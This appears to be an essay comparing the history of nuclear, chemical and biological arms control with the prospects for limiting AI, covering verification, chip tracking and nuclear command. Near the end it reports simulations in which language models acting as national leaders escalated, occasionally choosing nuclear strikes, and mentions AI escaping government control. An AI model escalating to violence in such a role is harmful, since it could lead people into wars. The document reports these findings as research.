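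Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* describes the steps Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev took towards limiting nuclear weapons. At Geneva in 1985 they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". At Reykjavik in 1986 they discussed eliminating nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because of Reagan's plan for missile defence. Gorbachev then agreed to treat the missiles in Europe as a separate issue. He accepted a deal to destroy about 1,850 Soviet missiles and about 850 American ones, and let American inspectors, whom Stalin's government would have called spies, live beside a Soviet missile factory.

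### Did fear for national survival help or hurt?

National securitization gave both governments their reasons to build atomic and hydrogen bombs, and later to sign the treaties. Kennedy and Nixon still put their own country first, and each accepted a limit because he thought it would make the country safer. This counts against the claim that naming a rival state as the threat always leads to a race. It also counts against expecting fear to produce restraint quickly, since the first limit on testing came eighteen years after Hiroshima, and only after a crisis that could have killed millions.

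No single condition explains all four cases. In 1963 the United States had about seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, so rough parity was not essential to a test ban, though it seems to have mattered for the SALT I missile freeze of 1972. Detection from a distance was enough for both of those agreements, while the 1987 INF Treaty needed on-site inspections. With only a few treaties between the same two rivals, it is hard to say which changes were necessary.

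The treaties also restrained less than their number suggests. The combined stockpile roughly doubled between 1963 and 1987. It might have grown more without them, but nobody can measure that. The largest cuts came after the Cold War eased. The American stockpile fell from about 24,000 warheads in 1987 to about 11,000 in 1994, partly through the new START I treaty and partly through cuts that each side announced on its own. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Washington no longer saw Moscow as a mortal enemy. That looks more like Wæver's desecuritization than the success of any warning about nuclear war.

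### After New START

If arms control depends on conditions like these, it should weaken when they disappear. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and, accusing Russia of cheating, left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. That left New START, signed in 2010, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers until it expired on 5 February 2026.

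The treaty had been failing for years. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that he could not let Americans into nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. He still promised to respect the limits. He later offered to keep them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer.

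Trump wants any new agreement to include China. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads, up from about 200 in 2020. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate", according to Fox News. Russia replied that Britain and France should join too. China has refused to take part because its arsenal is much smaller. Rough equality between the American and Soviet arsenals helped the two countries agree in 1972, but the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals are not roughly equal.

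In February the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks quickly. Six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that they were holding no dialogue. In late September the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Neither country now has a legal limit on its forces or a right to inspect the other's, though this does not prove that they are racing.

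On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement included no steps towards limits. Xi described nuclear weapons as a sword of Damocles hanging over humanity, although China's arsenal is growing fast. Trump said that a country needs only "about ten" of them but that deep cuts would be "a hard thing" for him to make, which illustrates what Rendall means by lock-in.

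The three presidents also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence about nuclear war. Reagan and Gorbachev issued it in 1985, two years before a treaty that eliminated thousands of missiles. Five nuclear powers, including Russia, endorsed the same words in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The sentence is therefore a poor guide to what governments will do next. Xi's omission of China's usual condition, that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, may be a more interesting sign. Disagreement over who should disarm first was already one of the main obstacles in 1946. However, one omission is thin evidence that China has changed its policy.

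## Chemical and biological weapons from military threat to ban

Almost every country has promised never to make, keep or use chemical or biological weapons, but the nuclear powers have never made such a promise about nuclear weapons. Some governments accepted bans mainly because they thought them unimportant, and the Soviet Union signed one and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. These cases don't fit well with the popular explanation that people found poison gas and germ warfare too horrifying to tolerate.

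A government can sign a treaty banning chemical or biological weapons and still keep its stockpile, or it can keep a stockpile for decades without using it.

### A ban before the weapon existed

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which no army had at the time. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The ban applied only to wars in which every country fighting had signed it.

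In April 1915 German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into Allied trenches. Since the gas came from cylinders, Germany could claim that it had kept to the wording about shells. It also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Britain and France soon began using gas too, and by 1918 it had killed about 90,000 people and injured around a million more. Those deaths were a small share of the war's total, partly because gas masks worked fairly well.

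After the war, American and British chemical companies wanted tariffs to protect them from foreign competition, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive budget cuts. Both warned the public that their countries had to prepare for terrible new gases. The warnings were greatly exaggerated, but hardly anyone contradicted them because opponents of gas were spreading the same fears. The public accepted that gas was a grave danger but rejected chemical arsenals as the remedy, and many people wanted a ban instead. A securitizing move meant to promote an arms programme thus helped the programme's opponents.

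At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, still proposed banning all use of it in war. The other delegates agreed because they thought they were repeating earlier promises and because the ban would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use in war of poison gas and "bacteriological methods".

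The Protocol allowed countries to keep making and storing these weapons. Many also reserved the right to answer a gas attack with gas, so in practice they had promised only not to use it first. The United States signed, but the Senate did not approve the Protocol for almost fifty years. Senator David Reed complained that it would force Americans to shoot and bayonet "the next savage race" they fought instead of blinding them with gas for an hour.

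### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 even though it had joined the Protocol. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret report for President Nixon's National Security Council, also lists Japan's use of gas in China and Egypt's in Yemen in the 1960s. None of the victims could retaliate with gas. Nazi Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas on a vast scale but did not use it against the Allied armies.

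Fear of retaliation explains much of this. Germany had developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier than any Allied gas, but its experts wrongly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider gas attacks on Germany and told them it was absurd to bring morality into the decision. The chiefs advised against the attacks because Germany would retaliate and gas was unlikely to decide the war.

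Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a book on what he calls the chemical weapons *taboo*, thinks the prospect of retaliation doesn't fully explain why the two sides didn't use gas. They burned each other's cities with incendiary bombs, although each knew that the other could do the same. Price and Tannenwald argue that years of treaties and condemnation had marked gas as a special kind of weapon whose use was unacceptable. Most historians of the subject also point out that armies were poorly prepared for gas warfare. Price and Tannenwald attribute this partly to the taboo as well, since legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

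Their best evidence comes from wars in which retaliation was unlikely. The United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective. France did not use gas in Algeria, and the United States did not use lethal gas in Korea. The Pacific case is less clear than they suggest, because until May 1945 an American gas attack on Japan might have led Germany to use gas in Europe. But President Roosevelt, who would have given the order, disliked gas and had publicly promised not to use it first, so the taboo probably had some effect on him.

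A competing explanation is that gas was not very useful. Wind could blow it back, and soldiers could protect themselves from it more easily than from other new weapons. Price and Tannenwald reply that military experts never agreed that gas was useless. Gas worked badly against trained soldiers with masks but much better against people without masks.

That could explain why Italy used gas in Ethiopia and not in Europe, but so could the taboo. Italian officials argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a "civilized nation", and many Europeans thought different rules applied to colonial wars. Both explanations predict that armies would use gas mainly against weaker peoples, so we can't tell from these attacks which explanation is right.

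### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

The United States began a biological weapons programme during the Second World War and expanded it afterwards. In 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist working for the government's arms control agency, visited the programme's main laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalls asking a colonel why the army was making anthrax there and being told that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

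Meselson thought the best reason to stop was that American research might show countries that could not afford nuclear weapons how to make biological ones, and convince them that the effort was worthwhile. Such countries would gain far more from a cheap way to kill large numbers of people than the United States, which could already destroy any enemy with its nuclear weapons. Meselson compared the research to inventing a hydrogen bomb that cost a dollar, when the United States was better off keeping weapons of mass killing too expensive for almost anyone else to buy.

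Meselson gave senators the military side of the argument in April 1969. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, he explained that a single aircraft could in principle spread germs over thousands of square miles, but that weather and differences in people's resistance made the results very hard to predict. People would take days to fall ill, and the germs would not damage missiles, so any country that attacked a nuclear power this way would be inviting a nuclear reply, which he called "absolutely lunatic". He agreed, though, that a small country without nuclear weapons might want germ weapons to deter an attack.

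Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked his friend Meselson what to do about chemical and biological weapons, and Meselson offered to write him some papers. After a review that took more than six months, Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up all biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The reasons he gave in public, printed in Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), concerned humanity as a whole. He said germ weapons could cause "global epidemics" and harm future generations, and that humankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction".

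These reasons are compatible with Meselson's, since an epidemic that spread around the world would also reach Americans. They are a case of what Buzan and Wæver call positive linkage. But Nixon kept the chemical stockpile to deter the Soviet Union, though he promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first and asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol. People found nerve gas horrifying too, so horror alone can't explain why he gave up only biological weapons.

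Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* offers a more calculating version of the national-interest argument. Secret American field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale, but Nixon may have hoped that giving them up would persuade poorer countries, wrongly, that the weapons had little military use and were not worth buying. He also had a political motive, because the United States was facing heavy criticism for spraying herbicides in Vietnam. In 1968, an army nerve agent had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep near a testing ground in Utah, which added to the pressure. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered to him.

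Nixon's next decision shows how public disgust could matter even to officials who did not share it. Toxins are poisons that living things make, such as the one that causes botulism, but chemists can make some of them too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, and Kissinger suggested giving up only those made by living organisms. Meselson's paper on toxins quoted a newspaper editorial: "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?" Nixon gave up all toxins in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the passage about the president's credibility had mattered to him. This is second-hand testimony from a participant in his nineties, but it is plausible, because Nixon could worry about looking like a hypocrite even if toxins did not horrify him.

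The military had no immediate use for toxins, and Meselson remembers biological weapons as a "slumbering topic" when he began working on them. Nixon therefore didn't have to persuade anyone that humanity was about to perish. He could give up the weapons and lose little, much as the delegates of 1899 and 1922 had banned gas when they thought the ban would change little.

### The Soviet Union signs and expands

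In the summer of 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. Nixon said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that only Canada had supported the draft before he did. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together until it changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making and keeping biological and toxin weapons, with exceptions for peaceful and protective work.

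The Biological Weapons Convention had no provision for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The American government could accept this because it had decided to give up its biological weapons whatever Moscow did. It still had nuclear weapons, and Nixon promised that intelligence agencies would watch other countries' programmes. This reasoning made restraint easy for the United States but did little to restrain the Soviet Union.

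Soviet leaders expanded their programme soon after signing. They set up Biopreparat, which officially worked on medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the Americans had just hidden their programme better. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they continued to fear the American programme after Nixon ended it because they could not verify his restraint. They may also have seen a chance to lead in a field the Americans had left.

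In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found this plausible but later led the investigation that traced the deaths to the plant. American officials had voiced suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them, and the Soviet Union faced no formal penalty. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit some of its laboratories, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years, before they gained access to the main military ones.

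Countries spent the 1990s trying to add inspections to the Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Meselson puts much of the blame on the drug companies' trade association, which assumed that factory visits would harm its members. After the United States had withdrawn, the former head of Merck, a large drug company, told him that Merck would have welcomed visits to its factories, though not to its research laboratories.

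American officials also argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat. The objection was serious because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a few vials are enough to replace a destroyed stock. Defensive work can look suspicious too. In the 1990s the Pentagon secretly built a small germ plant in the Nevada desert to find out how easily terrorists could build one, and critics said this broke the Convention.

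### From Iraq's gas attacks to inspections

In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, and in March 1988 it killed several thousand Kurdish civilians in the town of Halabja. Until the last year of the war, Iraq denied using gas. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, then told critics that they lived on a "civilized continent" and might see things differently. Price and Tannenwald point out that Iraq still claimed to support the general ban and defended its own attacks as an exception. Germany in 1915 had denied that gas was especially cruel, so they conclude that the taboo had grown stronger by the 1980s.

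The comparison is good evidence that governments had become ashamed to defend using gas. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price adds that when countries hide their use of gas, they help confirm that using it is abnormal. Yet shame didn't stop Iraq, and it faced few consequences. The Security Council condemned the use of gas but imposed no sanctions, and the United States kept giving Iraq military intelligence about Iran.

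The Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1992 and opened for signature in January 1993, went much further than the Geneva Protocol. Iraq had shown that these weapons were spreading. The Cold War had ended, and the Soviet Union had accepted the idea of foreign inspectors. Chemical companies, which had campaigned for gas in the 1920s, now supported a ban. Meselson recalls that the industry had a bad name after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* exposed the damage pesticides did, and that it wanted to be seen as opposing chemical weapons. Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help design the inspections, partly to make sure the rules would not hurt their business.

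| | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it bans | Developing, making and keeping the weapons; the Geneva Protocol covers use | Developing, making, keeping and using the weapons |
| Who inspects | No permanent inspectors | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| What happened to the best-known violator | The Soviet Union denied everything and faced no formal penalty | Syria lost its OPCW voting rights in 2021, and Western countries bombed some of its bases and chemical sites |

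By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Small or hidden stocks are harder to deal with. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of an American attack, after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force had used sarin again in 2017.

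Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued soon after the Damascus attack that it was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons, because both sides denied responsibility and so many governments were outraged. Later events make this look too hopeful. Syria continued its attacks while denying them, and Russia protected it in the Security Council. In 2018, according to the British government, Russian agents tried to kill a former spy in England with a nerve agent. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* notes that chemical weapons have been used in almost every decade since the First World War, and have returned in war, terrorism and assassination.

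### Law, stockpiles and use

Whether these bans count as successes depends on what one measures.

| | Law | Stockpiles | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical weapons | Ban on use from 1925 and on possession from 1993 | Very large until the 1990s; all declared stocks destroyed by 2023 | Repeated, mostly against people who could not reply in kind |
| Biological weapons | Ban on use from 1925 and on possession from 1972 | The United States destroyed its stocks; the Soviet Union expanded its programme | Very rare; Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War are the main confirmed case |

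Sears judged the Biological Weapons Convention by the law and Belfield judged it by the stockpiles, so they could disagree about whether it succeeded.

The Biological Weapons Convention has weaker checks than the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet armies have used biological weapons less, so inspections can't be the main reason for the lack of germ warfare. Armies probably avoided biological weapons because such weapons act slowly, are hard to control and might provoke nuclear retaliation. Inspections matter more for getting rid of stockpiles, since a government is unlikely to destroy weapons it values if it can't check that its rivals are doing the same.

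### How much does horror explain?

Price and Tannenwald reject the genetic version of the idea, held by some writers, that people have a natural aversion to poison. If people had a strong genetic aversion to it, German officials in 1915 and an American senator in the 1920s could hardly have defended gas as humane. People have also tolerated other horrifying weapons. American firebombs killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and governments went on bombing cities.

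Price thinks that the ban itself, which diplomats adopted without much conviction in 1925, helped create the horror that people now give as the reason for it. In the BackStory interview he says that people got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs, but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. Gas became more shocking the longer armies went without using it.

Horror at these weapons made bans popular and violations embarrassing. It probably also kept officers from planning to use gas, which made gas less useful when war came. But it did not protect people, including Ethiopians, Iranians, Kurds and Syrians, whose attackers needed an advantage and had no retaliation to fear. Nor did it persuade the great powers to destroy weapons they thought they needed.

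The United States reserved the right to answer a gas attack with gas until May 1991, when President George H. W. Bush promised to give it up once the new convention took effect. People had found gas horrifying for decades, but by 1991 the Soviet threat was fading, and American forces had just defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons, without using any of their own.

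## What separates restrained weapons from unrestrained ones, and where AI falls

Governments have mostly given up the weapons they could do without. People who doubt that security language matters much see this as the main lesson of the nuclear, chemical and biological record. They think a state limits a technology when it gains by doing so and can check that its rivals are doing the same, and that warnings about the survival of humanity change little.

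This view must explain why rivals so rarely agree on limits that would benefit both. Political scientists have proposed that agreement depends on what inspectors can see.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Arming is wasteful, much like war. If two rivals each build a hundred missiles, their relative strength stays about the same and both are poorer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion and ask why states don't agree to spend less. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors look wherever they like.

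Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or to start arming. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements, and then the two sides can't agree even if they both want to.

Coe and Vaynman set this out in a mathematical model. Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that inspectors detect it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit that the agreement creates, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving aside that people value the future less than the present, inspections can deter cheating if:

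(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose when the agreement collapses, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, inspectors need to be at least 33 percent likely to detect it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, they need to be 88 percent likely to. If detection rates above 60 percent required inspections so intrusive that they invited an attack, an agreement could limit only the slower weapon. This is discouraging for limits on AI, which advances much faster than a country can build battleships.

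Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

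The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could watch. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard".

In the early 1980s, the United States demanded the right to inspect any Soviet missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles limited where inspectors could go. The Americans also devised a factory sensor that would show whether a missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

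The documents show that leaders worried about exposure at the time, which is good evidence that the problem was real but weaker evidence that it decided the outcome. For example, Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, so the United States had reason to distrust him whatever inspectors found.

### When a weapon looks like a civilian product

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Inspectors have to look closely when it is low. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, close inspection reveals many other secrets.

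Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so an inspector inside one learns little about a country's tanks. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention wider dangers. They also saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

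Agreement is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". They examined 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with and placed five in this zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement on only one of the five, biotechnology.

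Space technology moved into the dead zone as it improved. In 1967, the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, when satellites did only a few things and American intelligence could tell what they were for. Ten years later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to prove it harmless. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Only two countries had to agree, and the Carter administration wanted a ban, so the difficulty of checking compliance probably mattered a good deal. Relations also worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but Vaynman and Volpe say the talks had stalled before then.

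The Biological Weapons Convention is a difficult case for the theory, which predicts that such an agreement should fail. Vaynman and Volpe count the Convention as support because it had no adequate way to detect cheating. That is a fair description of the Soviet programme, but the theory is hard to refute when both the absence of a treaty and a signed treaty can count as evidence for it.

They expect attempts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors would have to examine a system's inner workings to tell whether it was military, and those workings could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of whether they possess it. Other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack but not for a system that nobody can stop.

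### What makes states want a limit

How easily compliance can be checked matters only if governments want a limit. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that whether they want one depends on a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of making a crisis worse. Military value matters most. States have banned weapons that leave fragments X-rays can't detect, because such fragments make wounds harder to treat without helping to win battles.

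Whether a limit works depends on how clear it is, whether armies can obey it in wartime, whether others can check, and how many countries must agree. Every soldier could understand the rule "no gas." In the early twentieth century, states also tried to limit how submarines attacked ships and how aircraft bombed cities, but these limits proved hard to follow in war and broke down. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which gives a similar list, adds that no outside authority can make a state comply. States mostly rely on the threat that if one stops complying, the others will too.

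What states would lose under a particular limit is a better guide to whether they will accept it than the military value of the whole class of weapon. Nuclear weapons are extremely valuable to the countries that have them, yet the superpowers limited them because neither side lost much by giving up atmospheric tests or a few hundred extra launchers.

### The conditions compared

The table compares the three older kinds of weapon with three uses of AI. The entries are judgements, especially those for AI, and other people would fill in some of them differently.

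| | Military value | Shared fear | Ease of checking | Number of holders | Rough parity | Security language before restraint? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, but extra warheads add little | Strong, especially after 1962 | Tests and silos visible from a distance; mobile missiles need inspectors | Two that mattered most | By 1972, but not in 1963 | Yes, from the 1940s |
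| Chemical weapons | Modest against troops with masks | Strong since the First World War | Hard without access to factories | Several, and many more could make them | Not needed | Yes, from the 1920s |
| Biological weapons | Low for countries with nuclear weapons | Moderate | Very hard | Few | Not needed for the American decision | Very little |
| Frontier AI training | Possibly very high, with great economic value | Strong among many scientists, uneven among officials | Large data centres are visible, but their purpose is not | A few companies, mostly in two countries | United States ahead by a disputed margin | Yes, but no mutual restraint yet |
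| Autonomous weapons | High | Moderate | Very hard, because software can remove human control | Many | No | Yes, but little restraint yet |
| AI in nuclear command | Low for the final decision, higher for warning and planning | Strong | Nearly impossible from outside | Nine | Not needed for a promise | Yes |

In each of the older cases, governments accepted a limit when they thought they would lose little by it, and this condition comes closest to being necessary for restraint. Verification seems necessary when a state has to give up something it values and fears that its rival will keep it. Nixon didn't think he needed germ weapons, so he could give them up without checking whether the Soviet Union was doing the same.

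Rough parity helps but isn't necessary, since countries agreed to the 1963 test ban without it. Negotiation is easier when few countries hold the weapon, though the ban on chemical weapons eventually covered almost every country. Security language is clearly not enough, since it also preceded the failed attempt to control atomic weapons in 1946, and the germ weapons case suggests that restraint can sometimes come without much of it.

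Three kinds of weapon can't establish much more than that. The table has six conditions, so many combinations of them would fit the record equally well. The cases also influenced one another, since the Geneva Protocol covered both gas and germs. All three ended in at least partial restraint, but a proper test would also need an equally careful study of weapons that nobody managed to limit. Vaynman and Volpe's larger set of technologies helps, but their theory deals mainly with how to check compliance.

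### Could rivals check each other's training runs?

The military value of frontier training makes it harder to restrain, but it may be easier to check than AI in general. Katzke and Futerman accept that states probably can't control all of AI, but they think a project to build superintelligence might be easier to distinguish and would not yet be integrated into the economy. A rival could look for signs of it in energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) likewise focuses on training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because rules on it look easier to verify.

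One proposal is to track advanced chips. According to Hatz, several plans treat them much as nuclear agreements treat uranium, as a scarce input that governments can control. Officials could record each chip when it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. Missing chips might point to a hidden data centre. But a register of chips would start with gaps, because smugglers have already moved some. Even a complete register would not show what people were using the chips for.

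Inspectors could also visit data centres, count the chips and measure how much power they used. This could easily create the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable models and be used for secret military work, and inspectors would also learn where it was vulnerable. The threats of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on would make this worse by giving each state a good reason to keep inspectors out.

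A third approach would be to check the training run. Inspectors would compare what a company had declared with what its chips had done, ideally without seeing the model. This check would serve the same purpose for AI as the factory sensor was meant to serve for missiles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* mentions a possible technical approach by the researcher Shavit.

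The nuclear methods have worked on real weapons. The 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that trained experts can independently check a physical measurement like this. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent that shows whether an AI system will cause harm before it does. Researchers are trying to interpret models' inner workings, but their methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

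A cap on computing power would avoid part of this difficulty, since inspectors would only need to measure how much computing a company had done. But the United States and China have not agreed on a cap, so neither has tried such checks on the other. Checks that work when a company cooperates might fail against a government that is trying to deceive inspectors.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends better tests for dangerous AI abilities, stronger security for models and incident reporting. Governments could adopt these measures without waiting for an international agreement. They would make AI safer, but a rival would still have to take much of this on trust.

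Coe and Vaynman suggest some ways to make inspections less dangerous. A neutral body could do the inspecting and report only whether a state had broken the rules, but both sides would have to believe that spies had not penetrated it. Iraq had good reason to doubt that about its inspectors. Better sensors would let states check more from a distance. Open societies are easier to watch, since American companies, for example, publish a good deal about their plans and a free press reports on them. The United States would therefore probably need inspections more than China would, just as it needed them more than the Soviet Union did.

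### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Autonomous weapons meet few of the conditions that helped restrain earlier weapons. Drones are already in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, and a software update could let a drone that needs human approval choose targets by itself, only hours after it passed inspection. A ban on weapons that act without human control is also less clear than "no gas", since people disagree about how much control a tired operator has when approving a machine's suggestions every few seconds.

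Armies might also find such a ban hard to obey in wartime, as they did with the rules for submarines. If an enemy jams the link between a drone and its operator, the drone has to act alone or become useless. Scharre and Lamberth still think states could restrict particular uses, even though a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible. They argue that fear of reprisal restrains armies in war more than the world's disapproval does, so each army would also have to believe that if it broke the rule, its enemy would break it too.

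A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is much easier to make. A government gives up little by refusing to let a machine decide on nuclear war, and most leaders probably don't want to hand over that power. Simulations give them another reason to be cautious. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models acted as national decision-makers. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour.

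Governments give up little by making the promise, as with the gas ban of 1899, and nobody outside a nuclear command centre can check whether a government is keeping it. The promise also leaves out much of the danger, because AI can shape a decision without making it. The Pentagon plans a faster military network that would use AI to sort and analyse information for commanders and would connect to nuclear command systems. A president might make the final choice in a few minutes, using information that software had largely put together.

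The Federation of American Scientists wants independent review of AI systems used around nuclear weapons, records of what they do, and tests of how people work with them. Governments have their own reasons to adopt these measures, since a false warning could lead them into a war they didn't want.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, but many critics think the two technologies are too different to compare. The most important difference may be economic. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that nuclear weapons have purely military value, while AI could bring both military power and profit, so the reasons to build it reinforce each other. A country that limits AI training may therefore also give up new medicines and economic growth.

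AI is also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A spy who stole a bomb design in 1945 still needed uranium and enormous factories, but someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself and needs only enough chips to run it. Controls that have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades might therefore do much less to slow the spread of AI.

Citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development and that it moves faster than diplomacy. Negotiators could spend three years agreeing on a limit for a kind of system that is obsolete by the time they finish. Fujimoto and Benz still prefer the nuclear comparison to others because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers learning to check on each other.

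Deterrence may not carry over to AI. It works on governments that want to survive and that control their own weapons. A government that has lost control of an AI system can't promise to hold it back, and threatening that government won't help.

Hatz replies that people can learn from a comparison even when the cases differ. For example, one study in her review concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

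### What words can change

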